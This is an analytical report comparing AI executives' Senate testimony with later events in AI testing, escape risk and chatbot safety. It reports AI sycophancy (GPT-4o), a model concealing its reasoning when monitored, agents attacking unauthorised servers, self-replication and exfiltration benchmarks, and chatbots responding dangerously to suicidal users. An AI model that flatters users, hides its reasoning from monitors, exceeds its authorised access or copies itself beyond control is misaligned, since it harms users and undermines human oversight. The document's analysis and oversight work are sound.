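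A licensing regime can also protect the companies that can afford to comply, as Marcus warned the senators. Altman said the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, leaving smaller companies and open-source projects room to work. Altman's support for regulation later weakened. Speaking to another Senate committee in May 2025 about a proposal for a federal agency to set AI standards, he said, "I don't think we need it", as Tech Policy Press recorded.

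All of this is consistent with what he said about GPT-4. He said that users could control the current model but that later models might be dangerous, and he asked for laws to deal with the later ones.

### Three versions of the testing promise

Altman's account of OpenAI's testing became narrower each time he put it in writing.

| Where he said it | What OpenAI does before a release |
|---|---|
| Spoken statement, 16 May 2023 | Extensive testing, detailed outside reviews and independent audits for "any new system" |
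| Prepared statement | Extensive testing for "each new version of our models", with outside experts engaged "for feedback" |
| Written answers, 22 June 2023 | Extensive testing for "any completely new model" and a subset of the tests for "small tweaks" |

Altman's written answers describe a much narrower safety review than his spoken testimony suggested. He wrote that a safety board reviewed only models likely to be significantly more capable than earlier ones. Other models did not go to the board, "though they may still receive a range of evaluations".

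Kennedy had also asked for a specific list of the tests a model must pass. Altman sent the GPT-4 system card and a description of the process, but no list of tests with pass marks. He wrote that OpenAI sometimes set a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of requests in a risk category, and at other times judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" on a reasonably stable view.

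For GPT-4 itself, the promise was largely true. OpenAI spent more than six months evaluating and improving the model after training it, and brought in outside experts to look for faults, a practice called red teaming. But "independent audits" was already a generous description, because the prepared statement says only that OpenAI thinks outside validation is important and gives one example, a preliminary evaluation by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group.

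### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Two years later, a minor update showed what such testing could miss. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users a new version of GPT-4o. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this excessive eagerness to please sycophancy. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in Simon Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer review, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks that the update had been through:

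- **Automated tests** of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality gave generally good results.
- **Safety tests** looked mainly for direct harm by malicious users, and also at answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
- **A trial with a small number of users** suggested that they liked the new version.
- **Experienced staff** tried it by hand. Some said that it "felt" slightly off, but sycophancy was not one of the things OpenAI had told them to look for.

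None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to launch a model measured sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI did test for hallucination (confidently making things up) and deception, but it used the results more to track progress than to block a release.

The company's early assessment was that several changes had each looked beneficial but together had caused harm. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which favoured agreement because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

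The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because flattery tends to please the people rating it. The only useful warning came from staff who disliked how the model felt. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good scores, released the update, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call."

OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly. By Sunday 27 April the model was clearly misbehaving, and that night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Altman had told the Senate that OpenAI offered its most capable models through its own services partly so that it could act on problems, and in this case it could. But it had failed to predict the model's behaviour, even though it had designed the training, run the tests and heard the doubts.

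The review concludes, "We can't predict every issue", which matches what Altman conceded in his prepared statement. Its other main lesson, that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch", is harder to reconcile with his written answers, in which he said small tweaks justified fewer tests. OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, reliability and honesty as reasons to block a release, and to publish known limitations even for minor updates.

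### OpenAI's testing up to late 2026

In December 2023, OpenAI came closer to the list Kennedy wanted when it published its Preparedness Framework, a policy on testing models for severe risks. The first version rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower once safeguards were in place.

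OpenAI revised the framework on 15 April 2025, ten days before it finished releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o. The new version tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It removed persuasion, which Altman had described to senators as a great concern and suggested as a threshold for licensing. Keeping the persuasion category might not have caught the GPT-4o problem, since the category covered changing people's beliefs and the model's fault was agreeing with them. The revision also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

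OpenAI's testing became faster after GPT-4. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of the original GPT-4o into about a week. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine new models, and OpenAI answered that automation had made its evaluations more efficient. OpenAI has since released models at a pace that leaves little room for the six months of testing GPT-4 had. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, eleven weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra. Six months of testing after training would have required OpenAI to finish training GPT-6.2 by the middle of May, well before GPT-6 Astra came out. Time is a crude measure of testing, because automated tests can cover more in a day than people can. But some faults emerge only through long use, and the staff who had doubts about GPT-4o found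 them by using it.

OpenAI has been uneven in publishing its test results. In his prepared statement, Altman called it vital that companies working on the most powerful models test them internally and externally and publish the results. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan quoted that passage back to him in a 2024 letter that also cited warnings from OpenAI insiders. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

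OpenAI has since done better with smaller releases. Its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the lesser model GPT-6.1 Terra, covers hallucinations, deception, obedience to restrictions and conversations about mental health with simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers much the same topics for a routine October update. The 2025 review said OpenAI should have taken these kinds of behaviour more seriously.

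Outsiders also test the main models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute and the safety laboratory Apollo Research evaluated Astra's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. The institute also examined how easily people can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning (its monitorability).

Altman told Kennedy that independent experts should be able to say whether a model complied with stated safety thresholds. Auditors also need the relevant records to do this. After the Hugging Face incident of 2026, OpenAI gave information to two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research. Senator Blumenthal's office, citing The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and supplied data on only one week of the agents' activity. Blumenthal asked Altman whether OpenAI had restricted an independent audit, three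 years after Altman had recommended such audits to him.

Disclosing a weakness doesn't necessarily stop a company from releasing a model. According to the same letter, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it was aware of being monitored. It released the model anyway. Axios reports that, for the first time at OpenAI, other AI models played a significant part in supervising the training, so people had also delegated some of the checking to AI.

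OpenAI can answer that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. After the incident, it built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task attacks targets it isn't authorised to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in its public version, and that Astra never did. OpenAI also gave a limited set of organisations access first and restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a smaller group of testers. The improvement is large, but OpenAI designed the test, and a model that notices it is being monitored may also notice that it is being tested.

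The testing promise *held in part*. OpenAI has continued to test its major models extensively and to involve outside experts, and it now publishes much more than it did in 2023. But the phrases "any new system" and "independent audits" were overstatements. According to OpenAI's own review, it used outside red teaming for frontier models and risky new products, but not for updates like the one to GPT-4o. The written answers to Kennedy in 2023 had described roughly the same limits.

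### Can a model copy itself and escape?

Altman gave Kennedy one example of a test that a model should have to pass, which was whether it can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild." Such a model could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control and keep running there, so switching off the original would no longer stop it.

OpenAI had already had GPT-4 tested for this. Altman's prepared statement mentions ARC's evaluation of "certain autonomous actions" but not the result, which is in the system card he later sent to the committee. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. According to the card, ARC had not tested the final version or trained the model further for the task, and a reliable judgement would require both. The test was less thorough than the one Altman was recommending.

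Later results seem to conflict because some tests covered more of an escape than others. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, from Meta and Alibaba, had made working copies of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials, respectively. The models already had access to their own files, so they did not need to steal them from a guarded server.

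In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which divides replication into 20 groups of tasks. The strongest of the five models it tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the groups, and in nine on the hardest versions of the tasks. The institute concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of self-replication, because they still failed at some necessary steps, such as passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. It also found that they were improving rapidly. In December 2025 it reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent, in conditions simpler than the real world.

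The Hugging Face incident showed that agents could already reach outside servers, one of the steps an escape would require. Astra then became the first OpenAI model to reach the framework's critical level for cybersecurity, which Axios describes as the potential to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. Stealing a model's parameters from a secure server would take much the same skill.

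Yet replication has become less prominent in OpenAI's own rules. The 2023 framework covered it under model autonomy. The 2025 revision moved it to a list of research topics, outside the categories whose thresholds trigger required safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that these topics did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. According to the GPT-6.2 card, the company still tracks only the three categories it chose in 2025.

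Governments have responded to the concern but mostly left testing to the companies, and none of the measures in force requires a model to pass the test that Altman proposed to Kennedy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest. It required developers of the most powerful models to report what their own testing had shown about "self-replication or propagation", but it set no standard for them to meet, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions models making copies of themselves as a possible risk. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control, but lets them choose the tests. In September 2026 Blumenthal was still urging Congress to pass his bill to make independent audits mandatory.

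## Meta in September 2023: reassurance from the limits of AI

On 19 September 2023, a week after Dally testified, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the Senate Intelligence Committee a written statement. Dally had argued that people could control AI however capable it became, while LeCun described how much it still could not do. He wrote in *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023) that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, had "limited abilities to reason" and that even the most powerful AI systems were "quite far from approximating human intelligence."

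These limits could reassure a senator, because an AI with few abilities seems to need little control. Whether that reassurance was justified depends on how long the limits lasted and whether a weak AI really is easier to control.

### What LeCun wrote

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. He explained that developers train language models to fill in blanks in text, which teaches the models to represent meaning and style. He admitted that the results had surprised people in the field, including him, but warned that fluent language could make a model seem more intelligent than it was. He noted that a child easily learns to clear the table and load the dishwasher, while AI had "not reached the level of domestic robots".

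LeCun never wrote that these limits made AI safe. He qualified his claims with the phrase "as the technology exists today", expected bad actors to use AI, and accepted that some of its uses would be hard to predict, "which can be alarming". But he next argued for openly sharing current AI models. Nobody can recall a model after it is released this way, and it is easier to justify giving everyone a weak model than a strong one.

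### Altman on jobs and Ng on catastrophe

Altman had described a different limit in May 2023, when he was reassuring Senator Blumenthal about employment. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he said that GPT-4 and similar systems were "good at doing tasks, not jobs", which suggests that a person will still hold the job and hand parts of it to the model. Moments later, he partly weakened that reassurance by predicting that GPT-4 would automate some jobs entirely.

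Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who runs the investment firm AI Fund, drew more explicit conclusions from AI's limits. On 6 December 2023 he took part in a forum on AI risk hosted by Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues, which was a discussion rather than a committee hearing. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), published on his firm's website, Ng wrote that he saw no plausible path from AI to human extinction. He also thought that making a biological weapon would remain very hard with AI's help, and compared this to winning an Olympic medal, which advice from ChatGPT does not enable anyone to do.

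Ng wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI, such as medical devices, rather than the underlying technology. He accused large companies of exaggerating the dangers to get rules that would keep out competitors. His firm backs new AI companies, which would benefit if Congress took his advice.

### How the limits have fared

AI has moved furthest from LeCun's description in mathematics. De Toffoli and Duede list the main results of 2026 in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a question about fluid motion with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Hundreds of solutions to other open questions followed in October.

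On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that every step had passed checks by several programs.

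AI's progress on software tasks tests Altman's distinction between tasks and jobs. By early 2026, METR estimated that the best model could complete about half of the tasks that take a person twelve hours. Such tasks are longer than a working day, but a job also involves deciding which tasks are worth doing. Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, makes a similar point about the Riemann proof. His *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) calls the result amazing but argues that AI could not have managed it alone, because Alpöge guided the work for months. On that account, the model completed tasks within a job that a mathematician did.

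Of the limits LeCun described to the Senate, the lack of household robots has the least evidence against it. IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), citing The Korea Herald, reports that he said in Seoul in October 2026 that nobody had built a robot that could do a task without being trained for it, or a car that could drive itself anywhere, although a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice. This is a harder test than the one he gave the Senate, because a robot that loads dishwashers after thousands of practice runs would fail it but still be a domestic robot. LeCun also has a company to promote that is working on the problem, so his remarks alone can't establish how good household robots have become.

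| Stated limit | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language models have limited abilities to reason (LeCun) | Overtaken | Models now help to solve research problems in mathematics that had defeated experts |
| The most powerful AI is far from human intelligence (LeCun) | Held for 2023 | He was describing the systems of the day; whether it is still true depends on the definition of intelligence |
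| AI has not reached the level of domestic robots (LeCun) | Held for 2023 | He still sees a large gap, though he now describes it differently |
| GPT-4 does tasks, not jobs (Altman) | Held in part | It fitted how most people used GPT-4, but Altman himself expected some whole jobs to go |
| Making a biological weapon remains very hard with AI (Ng) | Untestable | Ng did not say how hard, or for whom |

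Ng offered a way to check his view of biological weapons. He expected drug companies to start producing many new cures quickly and cheaply before AI put such weapons within reach of a poorly funded group. Few witnesses have named a warning sign in advance. Ng's works only if well-funded companies gain the capability before poorly funded groups do, and if new drugs become visible before new weapons.

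### What LeCun says the results leave out

LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which had raised over $1 billion by spring 2026, according to Brown University (2026). He told an audience at Brown that the industry's bet on language models reaching human-level intelligence was "complete BS". His alternative is a world model, a system that predicts the results of its possible actions and can therefore plan. It would learn from video, sound and other noisy data as well as text.

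LeCun doesn't deny that language models are useful. But when Gamble, whose firm has invested in AMI Labs, asked him in an interview for *AI for the Real World* whether today's models would lead to human-level intelligence, he replied "Absolutely no". Ten days after the Riemann announcement, IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported him repeating that training on text alone could never produce it. He had already responded to people who saw the proof as the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by joking that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. Imperatrice's *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »* (2026) quotes the remark in French.

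He explains the successes by saying that code and mathematics consist of predictable sequences, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict. This has some merit, since Lean shows immediately whether a step in a proof is valid, while work in a kitchen gets no such exact feedback. But nobody could have predicted the Riemann proof in any ordinary sense, since mathematicians had failed to find one for more than 150 years.

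LeCun has also changed his account of what language models do badly. In 2023 he told senators that they were weak at reasoning, which he called a prevalent feature of human intelligence. By October 2026 he accepted that they did very well at mathematics and said their main weakness was in understanding the physical world. He may be right about that weakness, and it matters a great deal for robotics. It matters less for controlling AI, because an AI can do serious damage without understanding the physical world. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, worked entirely through software.

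### Is a weak AI easier to control?

Marcus largely agreed with LeCun about the technology. In May 2023, he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that people would one day look back on the AI of 2023 as unreliable, limited in its reasoning and unable to plan properly. But he was far more worried than LeCun, and said of current AI systems that "we cannot remotely guarantee that they're safe".

Marcus gave examples of harm that required little intelligence. One language model seemed to have played a part in a person's suicide. Its replies included a question about why the person had not done it earlier, but no suggestion to get help. Another model gave a user who claimed to be 13 advice on deceiving her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. A model with better judgement might have detected the danger in both conversations. Poor reasoning can therefore make an AI harder to control, in the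 sense that its developer can't rely on how it will respond.

Risk also depends on the number of users. Ng himself argued that a chatbot with 100 million users carries much greater risk than a research project with 100, and his argument applies however clever the chatbot is. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 caused concern because of what it told a very large number of people, not because it was smarter than them.

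An AI that can't find flaws in software can't use them to escape from a test environment, even if its engineers have been careless. This is an important protection, but it comes from the model's inability rather than from anything its developer has done, so it can disappear when the developer trains a better model. A committee that relied on LeCun's 2023 account would have needed to ask the same questions again about each new generation.

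### Does a capable AI escape control?

LeCun's own reassurance no longer depends on AI being weak. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he told Forlini (2026) that the recent incidents with rogue agents, including the attack on Hugging Face, were "totally preventable". He blamed poor oversight and sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed", and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

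He is right about the sandboxes but misdescribes the agents, because OpenAI never asked them to attack another company. The incident still supports his broader point that ability alone did not cause the loss of control, since OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards and left its monitors off.

Ng tried to quantify the risk of the most extreme case, in which AI takes over and wipes out humanity within 100 years. He divided it into three steps and estimated the chance of each.

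| Step | Ng's estimate | His reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| A leading AI adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity | Under 0.1 percent | AI already knows that people want it to obey the law and avoid harm |
| Other leading AIs fail to notice and stop it | Under 1 percent | Companies, academics and others are getting better at spotting the risks |
| It gains the means to kill everyone | Under 1 percent | Safeguards protect nuclear weapons and similar tools |

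Multiplying the three figures gives at most one chance in ten million. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and its assumptions debatable. It is useful because critics can see exactly where they disagree with it.

Ng's multiplication is valid only if his estimates of the AI going unnoticed and gaining dangerous means assume that a leading AI has already gone wrong. Other systems built by similar methods might then share the fault, and an AI capable of hiding its plans might also be good at obtaining weapons. If each of those two chances were 50 percent instead of 1 percent, the combined probability would rise to one in 4,000, even with Ng's first estimate unchanged. Nobody knows the right figures, but the result depends heavily on how closely the failures are linked.

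The events of July 2026 bear on two of Ng's reasons, though they fell far short of the catastrophe he was estimating. Some of OpenAI's agents left the message board on ethical grounds while others carried on, so knowing what people want does not guarantee that an AI will do it. Hardly any considered alerting a human, but they all came from one company, so this does not fairly test whether rival AIs would raise the alarm. OpenAI's later calculation about its unused monitors suggests that software can do what Ng described if people build it for that purpose and turn it on.

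Alexandr Wang, Meta's present head of AI, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Ng's. After the Riemann announcement, he wrote that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. He thought it equally hard to imagine them controlling an AI a thousand times more capable than humans in every field (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Three years earlier, Meta's chief AI scientist had reassured senators by pointing to the limits of AI, using dishwashers as an example. Wang's first claim is close to true by definition, since nobody controls a process without constraints. He also rejected the idea that such a future was inevitable and urged the industry to choose a different path.

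The Riemann proof is an example of people keeping control of a very capable AI's work. Hardly anyone can read the proof, which would fill about 60,000 pages according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). Mathematicians could still decide whether to accept it, because a much simpler program can check every step, and this doesn't require understanding the whole proof. The proof also has no effect until somebody uses it. An agent that sends emails, spends money or changes a company's servers is harder to check this way. No program can determine from the action alone whether the owner wanted it, and the agent may already have acted by the time a person looks.

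## Claims that chatbots refuse harmful requests

A chatbot can do harm with text alone, for example by encouraging suicide or explaining how to make a bomb. In 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft told senators that their chatbots refused requests for such text, which amounted to claiming that the chatbots would behave predictably.

### What Altman and Smith told senators

In his opening statement on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman said GPT-4 was more likely to refuse harmful requests "than any other widely deployed model of similar capability", according to Hendrix's transcript. He gave no refusal rate for GPT-4 or any rival. Senator Mazie Hirono later shortened his claim to GPT-4 "can refuse harmful requests" and asked what he considered harmful. Altman named violent content, content that encourages self-harm, and adult content. He said "we refuse all of it" only about adult content, explaining that OpenAI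 could not reliably separate the harmless kind from the rest.

When Senator Jon Ossoff asked about children, Altman said users had to be 18, or at least 13 with a parent's permission, and that people got around this "all the time". He said OpenAI therefore tried to make its product safe for everybody, and left out some things it would have allowed if only adults used it. Ossoff warned him that senators would "look very harshly" on technology that harms children.

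Four months later, Senator Josh Hawley questioned Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, about children's use of the chatbot in Bing. Smith was under oath. He said that "in most cases" people of any age, and especially children, could not use it to harm themselves or others. When Hawley asked how Microsoft achieved this, Smith described two safeguards, recorded in Miller's transcript:

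- A classifier identifies dangerous questions. His examples were someone asking how to commit suicide that night or how to blow up a school the next day.
- "Meta prompts", which are standing instructions to the model, then stop it from answering. In reply to a question about suicide, the chatbot would typically encourage the person to get counselling and explain how.

Smith called this design the heart of the industry's best practice and said it was "going to get better". Hawley found the answer helpful. He did not ask how often the safeguards failed, and asked next where Microsoft stored children's data.

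### How the filters work and where errors enter

Companies differ in the details, but Smith's answer and OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describe much the same process:

1. A classifier, which is a program trained on examples that people have labelled, scores how closely a message resembles the dangerous ones.
2. If the score passes a threshold chosen by the company, the system treats the message as dangerous. It may withhold an answer or show the details of a helpline.
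3. Otherwise the model reads the message, along with its standing instructions and the conversation so far, and writes a reply. Its training also affects what it writes. OpenAI has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold instructions for self-harm and to respond with sympathy.
4. A classifier checks the reply and blocks it if it breaks the rules. OpenAI applies stronger protections to minors.

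Gary Marcus told Senator Hirono in 2023 that researchers could not yet build an AI that could recognize everything that counts as harm. Developers instead collected labelled examples and checked whether a new message resembled them, which he thought was too narrow. A chatbot may miss a message from a person in despair if the wording doesn't resemble any of the examples.

A company must also choose the threshold at which its classifier flags a message. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05 percent of messages, or 500 in every million, showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a classifier catches 95 percent of those and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the others. Out of a million messages, it would catch 475, miss 25 and flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly 19 of every 20 alarms would be false. Raising the threshold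 would reduce the false alarms, but the classifier would then miss more people in danger. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and compares it to testing for a rare disease. In August 2025 it said that when harmful content got through, it was usually because the classifier had underestimated how serious the content was.

Mistakes also happen because a question that looks ordinary can mean something quite different given what the user wrote an hour or a week earlier. Both of Smith's examples were explicit and complete in a single sentence, so they are among the easiest for a classifier to catch.

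OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. This weakness is serious because people who rely on a chatbot for support are likely to have long conversations with it. Neither Altman nor Smith mentioned it in 2023, though OpenAI says it learned of the problem over time.

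### The lawsuits and the parents' testimony

OpenAI published that statement on 26 August 2025, the day the parents of Adam Raine sued the company. Adam was a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April. According to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, his parents allege in the lawsuit that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with Adam, six times as often as he did.

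His father, Matthew Raine, testified on 16 September 2025 before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley, who had heard Smith's assurance two years earlier. Raine said ChatGPT had gone from helping with homework to being a "suicide coach". Megan Garcia testified at the same hearing about her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who died in 2024 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. She said that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to talk to a human and get help. Smith had said Microsoft's chatbot would typically give that advice.

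Both parents had sued the companies they were describing. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. His parents' figure and OpenAI's could both be correct, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still respond dangerously at other moments, a pattern OpenAI had described in August.

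More families have sued since. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that a court had coordinated a number of cases into one California proceeding. The company asked people to "reserve judgment", saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. In June a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). In October Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

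OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations and that its classifiers have let harmful content through. The families' lawsuits go well beyond this, alleging that ChatGPT harmed particular people and that OpenAI is legally responsible. These claims are much harder to prove than a filter failure, since suicide usually has several causes and a complaint gives only one side's account.

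In May 2023 Senator Lindsey Graham asked OpenAI's Sam Altman whether the company claimed protection under Section 230, the law that generally protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Altman said it did not, and that companies should have "clear responsibility".

A second company, Character.AI, lets customers talk to invented characters, often for companionship. Garcia sued it in October 2024, and other families followed. In November 2025 the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others, so it is unknown what a court would have found. Futurism reported that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026.

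Character.AI removed minors from these conversations, which suggests that it did not think filters alone were enough to deal with the danger. That decision is better evidence of how well the chatbots refused harmful requests than the bankruptcy is, because companies fail for many reasons.

### OpenAI's published results

OpenAI began publishing more detailed results after the Raine lawsuit. The May 2026 figures below come from OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), and all concern suicide and self-harm.

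| Date | What OpenAI measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Automated test of over 1,000 difficult conversations | 91 percent of replies as intended, up from 77 percent for the August version |
| October 2025 | Clinicians' ratings of replies in difficult conversations | 52 percent fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
| October 2025 | Estimate from real use of ChatGPT | 65 percent fewer replies that fell short |
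| October 2025 | Difficult long conversations | Over 95 percent reliable |
| May 2026 | Long conversations in which the risk emerges gradually | Safe replies up by 50 percent |
| May 2026 | Risk spread across separate conversations | Safe replies up by 39 percent |

OpenAI tested ChatGPT on conversations chosen because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The score of 91 percent therefore does not mean that ChatGPT failed 9 percent of its suicidal users. The estimate from real use, a 65 percent reduction, is more relevant, but we cannot tell how many failures remain without knowing the original number.

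OpenAI's tests may also make its newer models look safer than they are. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company based the tests on cases its existing models were not yet handling well. A model's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a later model would probably do somewhat better on earlier failures even if it were no safer. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Sensitive Conversations*, AI graders check whether replies break OpenAI's own policies. The clinicians' judgments are a useful second check, though the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time about whether a reply was desirable.

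The results for 2026 are harder to interpret. The May announcement reported a 50 percent increase in safe replies but didn't give the starting or final rate. The share of safe replies could have risen from 40 to 60 percent, or from 60 to 90 percent. It cannot have started at the "over 95 percent" reported in October, because a rate that high cannot rise by half. The May test was probably harder, and ChatGPT had evidently been handling the conversations in it much less reliably than the October figure suggested.

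OpenAI attributes part of the improvement to what it calls safety summaries, short notes about worrying things a user wrote earlier. The system keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when it detects a serious risk. The summaries directly address the problem of context, but a mistaken note could mislead the model. In OpenAI's evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy.

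The 39 percent figure was for GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced it in August 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, so even this recent result is for an older model.

### Outside tests in 2026

The best independent evidence that chatbots have improved comes from an evaluation published by Transluce, a research organisation, on 31 August 2026. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of models from eight developers. Over 30 clinical experts helped define the behaviours it measured, and automated judges scored the conversations.

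Transluce found that the newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and were much better than older ones at connecting people with human help. The newer models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 percent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 percent for three older models. One of those three was GPT-4o, and OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to it in April 2025.

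The newer models still had trouble when the danger was less obvious. Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task to help with. This is roughly the weakness Marcus had described, since a dangerous request may not look much like the labelled examples.

Transluce could test the older models only through the developer interface (API), so the consumer apps may have been safer. For current models, it found that the consumer apps were not generally safer than the developer versions, apart from showing banners with sources of help.

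Scale AI studied whether chatbots referred users in a mental-health crisis to help. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported that they were good at spotting distress but often did not make a referral. Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, reported that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google failed to do so in 35 percent of test conversations. The problem was worst in longer exchanges, where the models offered sympathy instead. This is compatible with Transluce's results, because a chatbot can avoid encouraging suicide and still fail to mention a helpline. In Smith's terms, the system recognised the danger but did not respond as it should have.

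OpenAI has also tried to involve other people, by letting parents receive safety alerts about their teenagers and letting adults name a trusted contact. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the child advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts, before and after OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. It published the results in October 2026 in *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. ChatGPT consistently refused explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers openly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, the parents' accounts received no alerts. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

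An alert depends on a system that detects the problem, so it can fail for the same reasons as a refusal. Having OpenAI's staff read the conversations isn't an easy substitute. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material.

### A small failure rate among a billion users

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) reported that more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If that share has not changed, about 1.5 million people now have such conversations each week.

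OpenAI does not give a failure rate for these users, so the rates below are invented.

| Share of these users who receive a bad reply | People affected each week |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 15,000 |
| 0.1 percent | 1,500 |
| 0.01 percent | 150 |

Even if ChatGPT responded well to 9,999 of every 10,000 people at risk, as in the last row, 150 people a week would receive a bad reply. Most of these replies would not lead to a death. Bad replies range from a missing helpline number to active encouragement. The estimate of 1.5 million is also uncertain, because OpenAI's system makes mistakes in detecting such conversations.

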